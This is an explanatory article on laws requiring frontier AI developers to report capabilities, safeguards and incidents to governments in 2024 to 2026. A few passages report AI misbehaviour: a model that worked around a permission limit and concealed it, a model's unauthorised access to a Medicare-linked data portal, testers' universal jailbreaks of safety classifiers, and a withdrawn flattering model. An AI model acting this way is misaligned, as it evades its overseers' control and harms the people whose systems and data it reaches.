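# Mandatory reporting by frontier AI developers to governments, and the lack of such rules in 2024 and 2025

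## What it means to report to a government on frontier AI

Mandatory reporting on frontier AI means that companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models must by law tell a government body which models exist, what dangerous things those models can do, what protections are in place, and what has gone wrong. Banks, airlines and drug makers have long had similar duties. In 2024 and most of 2025, almost no government had such rules in force for AI developers, and officials depended on what the companies chose to publish or share. The European Union's rules for the most capable models took effect in August 2025, California enacted a law the following month, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

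### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they proposed must be taken before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Their definition excludes narrow systems, even harmful ones. They thought a program built only to find toxic molecules, for example, called for more targeted rules.

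Legislators needed a threshold that companies could check themselves against, and most chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above that threshold, so a developer can qualify before its model is finished. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

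A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. In biology, the standard worry is that a model could let a non-expert design and make a weapon. Developers test for this with uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes one on virology protocols. Anthropic concluded that, with its safeguards, the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible".

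The risk of cyberattack is clearer with the same model, which could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic withheld it from general release largely for that reason. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Anthropic's tests found a related problem on a small scale. In one instance, the model worked around a limit on its permissions and covered up having done so. The company rated Mythos Preview its best-behaved model to date, but warned that its current methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems.

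California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act, covers many of the same risks. Its list of specified risks, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

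### What developers know and officials do not

A developer can observe its training runs, see test results it never publishes, and examine what its models did when employees gave them access to company systems. A government official has the finished product and whatever the company has written about it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, called this an "information deficit between industry and government" and cited it as a reason early drafts of the AI Act did not address foundation models.

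Regulators can learn more about a model once it is on sale, because users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces none of this information. The internal model may also be riskier than the public version. Companies keep "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, for research, and an internal model may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot has. Without oversight, regulators cannot compel a company to provide the information they need to oversee it.

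A developer can have a model for months, or even more than a year, before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the few public cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out six months later. An official briefing a minister in the summer of 2022 on what the best chatbots could do would probably have got it wrong, with no way of knowing.

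The interval was shorter for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model was likely to damage company systems. It published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Some officials knew of the model before the public did because Anthropic gave access to outside testers, including government organisations.

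Kwon and Casper noted that the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Officials in these industries begin oversight while the risks are least understood, whereas AI laws have mostly applied only once a model is released.

Developers have an incomplete knowledge of their own models too. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that specific abilities can appear quite suddenly as models grow, and that users keep discovering abilities and faults long after release. Years after OpenAI launched GPT-3, one user found that a nonsense string made it malfunction. A report can include only what the developer has found, so even an honest company will file a weak report if its testing is poor.

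### The 2023 case for a reporting duty

*Frontier AI Regulation* was an early and detailed argument for making developers report. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The argument rests on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because people keep finding ways around them. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained system) to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. If a company discovers a danger after that, it cannot recall the model. The paper therefore argues that rules covering only the use of AI, in policing or power supply for instance, would miss part of the risk, and that regulation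 has to cover development too.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that give regulators visibility into development, and mechanisms for enforcing compliance. The other two depend on reporting, because officials who do not understand the technology will set standards for the wrong things, and they cannot penalise breaches they do not know about. The paper treated voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection as complementary ways to provide this visibility. Its precedent for mandatory reports was the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires companies to disclose financial information every quarter and every year.

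They also thought governments could consider improving their visibility straight away, whereas licences made sense only for the highest-risk activities and might overburden developers of 2023's models. This seems the most persuasive part of the case, because a government that is unsure how dangerous a technology is has better grounds for asking questions about it than for forbidding it.

A year later, Kolt and colleagues added a second purpose for the duty, which is that it might change how developers behave. A company that must hand over its safety test results has less reason to rush the tests. The support for this is mostly analogy with aviation, finance and healthcare. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues expect a similar effect in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). They cite a finding that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate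 an audit, which is suggestive but only loosely related to AI.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Government records on the most advanced models would attract thieves, so they advised officials to ask only for what they clearly need and to show it to few people. They also warned that an agency without enough expertise could fall under the influence of the companies it oversees, and that regulation can entrench incumbents. The last warning deserves some weight because some of the group worked for those incumbents.

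In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators gave a reason to make reporting compulsory. They acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. Under a voluntary system, officials know most about the companies that are most willing to share information.

### How reporting differs from neighbouring rules

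Developers leave information out of public reports because competitors and attackers can read them. SB 53 separates public reports from confidential reports to the government. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it publishes a transparency report on its website, and may redact trade secrets and security details. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and these are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU Code makes a similar split. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, receives the full report on a model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The public gets a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same division for internal models. For example,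 knowing how a company splits its computing power between research and customers would help a regulator judge how fast AI is automating AI research, but publishing this would reveal the company's strategy to rivals.

Unlike a licensing rule, a reporting duty does not require a developer to wait for permission, so the company may go ahead even if the official who reads the report objects. Under the EU Code, a developer may even launch first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim version without delay.

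In government testing, officials examine a model or its safeguards themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The government testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Officials can test only what a company gives them, and the UK institute cannot demand a model because it is not a regulator.

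Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, usually gives nobody a claim for damages, though it may be what a regulator most needs to hear about. Liability can also discourage reporting, because a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to write down as little as possible. The EU Code states that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to ease that fear.

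### Four kinds of report

Reports fall into four kinds, which follow the life of a model. The earliest is notice that a model exists or soon will. Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the legal threshold for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody reported it. California has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper observed that SB 53 contains no registration mechanism, so the state has no list of the developers the law covers.

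The next report covers capabilities and safeguards and is due around the time of release. In the EU version, the Model Report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The report includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the AI Office can form its own view. It also describes the safeguards and their limitations. Developers generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

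Periodic risk summaries cover what happens between releases. SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. Six weeks of internal use, as with Mythos Preview, could fall entirely between two summaries. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal use, and they drafted questions to fill the gap. These ask how long models run without a person steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it.

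Incident reports are triggered by events rather than due on a fixed schedule. California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The Code requires less for near misses. A developer that follows it includes data on them in its report of a related serious incident, and updates its Model Report if a near miss materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

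## Which governments required reports in 2024 and 2025, and which did not

At the end of 2025, the European Union was the only major jurisdiction where a reporting duty written for frontier models was in force, and it could not yet fine companies that ignored the duty. California, New York and South Korea had passed laws that did not yet apply. China required AI companies to make many filings and reports, mostly about content and network security. Other governments had no such duty, though some had promised or drafted one.

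The table shows the position on 31 December 2025, with later start dates where a law already existed.

| Jurisdiction | Duty on paper | In force on 31 December 2025 | Enforceable on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Executive order of October 2023; proposed rule of September 2024 | Nothing since President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 | Nothing |
| California | SB 1047, vetoed 29 September 2024; SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 | Nothing (SB 53 from 1 January 2026) | Nothing |
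| New York | RAISE Act, passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Nothing (from 1 January 2027) | Nothing |
| European Union | AI Act, in law since 1 August 2024 | Duties for new models since 2 August 2025; older models have until August 2027 | No fines until 2 August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Government promise of July 2024, no bill | Nothing | Nothing |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed 6 January 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |
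| China | No frontier law; rules on generative AI services (2023) and cybersecurity incidents (2025) | Filing and content reports since August 2023; cybersecurity reports since November 2025 | Yes, for those duties only |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed 26 December 2024 | Nothing (from 22 January 2026) | Nothing |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, passed 28 May 2025, with no frontier reporting duty | A general duty to cooperate with government policy | No penalties |
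| India | No AI law; a 2022 cybersecurity rule covers attacks on AI systems | Cybersecurity reports within six hours | Yes, for cybersecurity incidents only |
| Australia | Proposal of September 2024 for mandatory guardrails, dropped December 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |

The EU deliberately gave developers a year to adjust to the AI Act's duties before the Commission could fine them, and two years to bring models already on sale into compliance. Most large Western developers signed the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still bound both companies, but a company that did not sign the Code had to find its own way to show that it complied.

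### Laws that covered part of the ground

Japan is the clearest example of a country with an AI law but no reporting duty for frontier developers. Under its 2025 Act, businesses are asked to cooperate with government policy, and officials may look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance. The Act, which is meant to promote AI research and use, contains no penalties or compute threshold.

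Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act covers frontier models, defined as those trained above a compute threshold that the government later set by decree at 10^26 operations. Developers must assess and reduce risks across the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. South Korea passed the Act nine months before California passed SB 53, but the Act took effect three weeks after SB 53 did, and the ministry promised at least a year without fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a very small amount for a frontier developer.

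India had no AI law. In March 2024 its IT ministry told platforms to get the government's permission before releasing untested models, then dropped the demand two weeks later after start-ups protested. India's November 2025 guidelines recommended a national database of AI incidents but did not legally require anyone to report to it. The older cybersecurity rule in the table would cover a theft of model weights but not a developer's discovery that its model can help someone make a pathogen.

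China has no law specifically on frontier models, but its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. Under these measures, a company that offers a generative AI service to the mainland public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. Inspectors can also require a company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works.

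Article 14 of the same Measures also requires a kind of incident report. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a provider must promptly remove unlawful content, adjust the model where necessary, and report both the incident and any user misuse to the authorities. Separate rules on deepfakes require a similar report. These duties cover what a public service shows its users, and the Institute noted that they have no direct tie to catastrophic risk. The Measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the mainland public, so under them a laboratory could run a powerful model internally for months without reporting anything.

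China's cybersecurity regulation of November 2025 goes a little further by requiring network operators to report serious incidents, within an hour for critical infrastructure and within four hours for most others. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's records could trigger that duty, but the hospital would have to make the report, and it might not know that an AI was responsible. Chinese officials probably had a better list of the models on sale than American officials did, but they did not obviously have a stronger legal right to be told about dangerous capabilities.

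### California's vetoed bill

California nearly enacted a much broader frontier AI law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to send the state's Attorney General a report of any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it and a statement of compliance every year.

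The reporting duties were a small part of the bill. It also required developers to take reasonable care that their models would not cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The Attorney General could sue over breaches, and some penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

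Most of the argument was about these heavier duties. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a state law could push talent out of California. Meta, Google and several of the state's Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

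Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it concerns who must report, and Newsom dropped it when he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

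Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 largely follows it. The new bill left out the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the annual audit. Anthropic endorsed it, and opposition was milder than it had been to the first bill. This sequence suggests that reporting was the least contentious part of Wiener's original proposal. But the political climate had also changed, so separating the reporting duty from the rest may not be the only reason it passed.

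### Why the other gaps persisted

The US federal reporting requirement depended on an executive order and ended when the presidency changed hands. The new administration objected to AI rules in general. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Three weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, and the fear of losing ground to China became a standard objection to new rules. In May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1, which left states free to legislate, but Congress passed no reporting requirement of its own.

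Britain had no reporting requirement in either year because the government kept postponing its AI bill. Labour promised in its June 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and repeated the promise in vaguer words in the King's Speech the next month. Ministers hoped to publish a bill by the end of 2024 but put it off into 2025. Press reports said they wanted to stay in step with the new US administration. In the summer of 2025 they decided on a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which they were already fighting over with the House of Lords. This decision delayed the bill by at least another year.

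In a debate on 8 January 2026, one speaker complained that the rules were due in that session of Parliament and had still not appeared (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker was mainly worried about business confidence, because companies had to prepare for measures that might be heavy-handed without knowing what they would be.

It also left officials short of information. *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the responsible department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. He thought some sector regulators would collect reports, but that these were unlikely to capture new kinds of harm from frontier models. He wanted ministers to stop finding out about such harms from the news. As a first step, he proposed that the government report incidents in its own use of AI in public services,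 ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and perhaps run a pilot database.

Canada proposed a reporting requirement but did not enact it. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have required anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to notify a minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The government introduced the bill in June 2022 and proposed amendments in late 2023 to cover general-purpose systems. Critics said the act left its most important definitions to later regulations. Bill C-27 also contained a long and contested reform of privacy law. It was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, which ended all unfinished government bills. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would put less emphasis on warnings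 and regulation.

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. In December 2025 it stepped back from that proposal and published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws (Reuters, *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*, 2025). The plan concentrated on attracting investment in data centres. It also set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI systems and advise existing regulators, according to the Department of Industry's *Keep Australians safe*. These functions do not require developers to report to the government.

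In California, Canada and Britain, the reporting duty was part of a much larger measure or plan, and was lost or delayed with it. Very few of the objections were to reporting. A government that wanted information soon would have done better to require it in a short, separate bill.

### The case for waiting

Some of the arguments for delay were good. Nobody in 2024 had a settled method for measuring dangerous capabilities, so a statute might have written the wrong questions into law. Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. Companies also had reason to worry that dozens of American states would each write their own forms and deadlines, though this was a stronger argument for a single federal reporting duty than for having no duty at all.

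Concern about competition with China is a weaker argument against reporting than against licensing, because a reporting duty does not delay a launch. A quarterly summary seems unlikely to determine which country leads in AI. Chinese companies already had to complete a filing before offering a chatbot to the public, which is a heavier requirement than any in SB 53.

Britain had more to lose from a reporting law than most countries, because its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already had the access to unreleased models that other countries wanted. In evidence to MPs on 8 July 2026, published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. As far as he knew, no country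 outside the United States had obtained such access by statute. He argued that the companies cooperated with Britain because the institute's testers were good at their work. He did not rule out a law, but wanted anyone proposing one to show that it would not put this access at risk.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, was not reassured. He pointed out that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had not evaluated the models and offered the committee more detail. He accepted that Britain could not stop a release or prevent capable Chinese models from spreading, so he thought the country had to become more resilient to such models.

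Narayan's argument is persuasive about testing but weaker on incident reports, which give officials different information. A test of a finished model shows what that model can do under the tester's conditions. It would not reveal that an earlier version had broken into another company's servers during training. If the developers cooperate because they find British testers useful, a duty to report accidents would not make the testers less useful. A company could still resent the duty and withdraw. Firms have held products back from a market over its rules before, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation there. But that dispute was mainly about data protection rules, which are far more costly to comply with than a requirement to file an incident form.

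A smaller country would have difficulty relying on reports made to other governments, because the most useful ones are confidential. A British official has no right to read what a developer sends to Cal OES or the AI Office, and would depend on those bodies to pass on what matters.

### What governments relied on instead

Without legal duties in place, governments obtained voluntary commitments from companies. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out which levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below them. They also agreed to share more detailed information with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate", with each company deciding what was appropriate.

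Companies mostly kept their promise to publish, though some missed the deadline. By the end of 2025 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including most of the leading American developers. It is much harder to judge whether companies kept their promise to inform governments, because there is no public record of what they told them. The published policies are plans for what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous, and they need not include what any particular model can do now.

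In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting framework under the G7's Hiroshima Process, with a questionnaire that asked AI developers how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and handle incidents. Twenty organisations had answered by the time the OECD analysed the results that September, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese technology and telecoms groups. The answers are public and follow a common structure, so they can be compared. They describe company-wide practices, such as a developer's process for handling incidents, but do not report individual incidents. Companies write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not check them.

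Governments learned the most from direct access to models. Several developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. In 2024 a committee of MPs, concerned by reports that some developers had not kept to this agreement, asked ministers which models the British institute had been unable to access and why, Computer Weekly reported. The committee also asked whether any developer had refused to make changes the institute requested.

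Government access to models improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to provide the US AI Safety Institute with major new models before and after release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and published their findings. The two governments therefore had first-hand evidence about a few models and did not have to rely on the companies' descriptions.

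Public documentation was less dependable. Most frontier developers publish a system card or model card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, when they release a model. In 2025 several cards came late or not at all:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It described the first release as experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.
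- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July, called it the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card about six weeks later.

None of these companies broke a law. OpenAI's explanation may have been right, since GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model. But under a voluntary system, developers decide what counts as a frontier model and when a model counts as released, and each of these developers chose the answer that suited its launch.

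### The Future of Life Institute's findings on incident reporting

The most systematic evidence on incidents comes from the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in December. It assessed five American and three Chinese companies on 35 indicators. Staff gathered public documents and sent each company a survey, and a panel of outside experts graded the results. The highest overall grade was a C+.

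One indicator covered how a company reports serious incidents and notifies governments of danger. The researchers found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). They found a commitment to tell a government when a model crosses a danger threshold at two of the five. Anthropic had promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its "ASL-2" standard, the level it applied to its less dangerous models. Google DeepMind said that it "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

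Outsiders can see when Anthropic's promise is triggered, because the company announces which standard each model falls under. It triggered the promise in May 2025 by applying the stricter standard to Claude Opus 4. Google's trigger depends on its own judgement that a risk is both material and unmitigated, and a company that believes in its safeguards may never reach that conclusion.

By contrast, the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had to report unlawful content and misuse under the 2023 Measures. Z.ai also told the Institute that it had contacts at the relevant government agencies and a protocol for reaching them within 24 hours, organised by type of risk, such as biological or cyber. This is Z.ai's own account, but no American company in the Index had published anything as specific.

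"No information found" refers only to public documents, and a company may have a process that it keeps private. OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal incident response plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, and that it had withdrawn an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o. Those arrangements help a company fix problems but do not commit it to reporting them to a government. The lack of public information is more striking because the EU's duty to report serious incidents had applied to new models since August.

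The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic regularly published reports on criminals and state-backed groups that had tried to exploit their models. These reports are useful to officials, but they cover misconduct by outsiders, and the company chooses which cases to include. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Institute could not establish how they used the agreement. The published terms allowed a developer to warn its three main competitors about a dangerous capability without telling any government.

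### The position in late 2026

By December 2026 more of these laws were in force. California and South Korea had required reports since January, the European Commission had been able to fine developers since August, and New York's law was due to take effect in a few weeks. The US federal government still had no statute, although the White House said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. This was accurate for Britain and Australia but too broad for California and the EU.

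In Britain, Parliament and the government had come to differ on AI regulation. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. The committee's report, published on 18 November, was in effect its reply. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, the sixth of which is the absence of mandatory incident reporting. Several of the others would limit what a reporting duty could achieve by itself. Officials have no statutory power to access a model, no power to halt a deployment and no independent check on companies' safety claims, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

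The committee, whose eleven members come from three parties, praised UK AISI and wanted it strengthened. It also said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Ministers were unconvinced, and on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said testing before release should not become a legal duty. Officials reportedly feared that UK AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

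Events that autumn had already shown that UK AISI could lose this access without any new law. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give it new models before release, then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British statute would not have prevented the request, and might have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments. But the episode weakens the case that voluntary access is the safe option. Because Britain can do only so much alone, the committee hopes it will pursue an international convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

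In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the breach did not become known until September. An Australian parliamentary committee cited the breach in October when it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 two years before, apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

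On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation that would require frontier developers operating in Australia to notify the government quickly of incidents. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the rules with significant penalties. The companies would also have to manage serious risks from their models, keep them secure during development and use, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and follow updated standards as the technology changes. A separate review of the Medicare breach asked the government to consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had not said how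 large the penalties would be or when it would introduce the bill.

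## The reporting rule the US government proposed in 2024

In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a reporting rule for frontier AI that was more detailed than any other government had drafted. It specified who would report, on which dates and about what, and BIS estimated how many hours the work would take. The rule never took effect, but it remains the best example from the period of how quarterly reporting could work.

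### The executive order behind it

The rule originated in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control as examples. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities.

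Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from interference. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights, and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

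The proposed rule would have separately required owners of large computing clusters, including cloud companies that trained no models of their own, to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Officials would have learned from these reports who was able to train a frontier model.

The order set interim thresholds until the department could write its own. The threshold for models was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The order covered a computing cluster if it was in a single data centre, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the maximum, so training would more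 likely take about a month.

Section 4.2 also directed the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. That part relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

BIS began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that day that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model, and share their safety data. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) noted in July, in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, that the department had still published no details of the requirements.

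### Who would have had to report

On 11 September, BIS proposed its permanent scheme in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) and gave the public a month to comment. The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. A foreign company training a model abroad had no duty to report. The rule applied to universities and research centres as well as businesses. It set no minimum revenue, although few small organisations could have afforded the computing power involved.

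The first trigger for reporting was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the figure that California later adopted. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one operation could halve its total. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

The wording left a gap, however, because the order had counted all the computing power used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule counted the power used in a "training run". BIS defined this as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but did not explain where one run ends and the next begins. A developer that trained a model in several stages, each below the threshold, might have argued that it had nothing to report. CCIA, a trade body for technology and telecoms companies, complained in *Comments of the Computer & Communications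 Industry Association* (2024) that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities that did not count.

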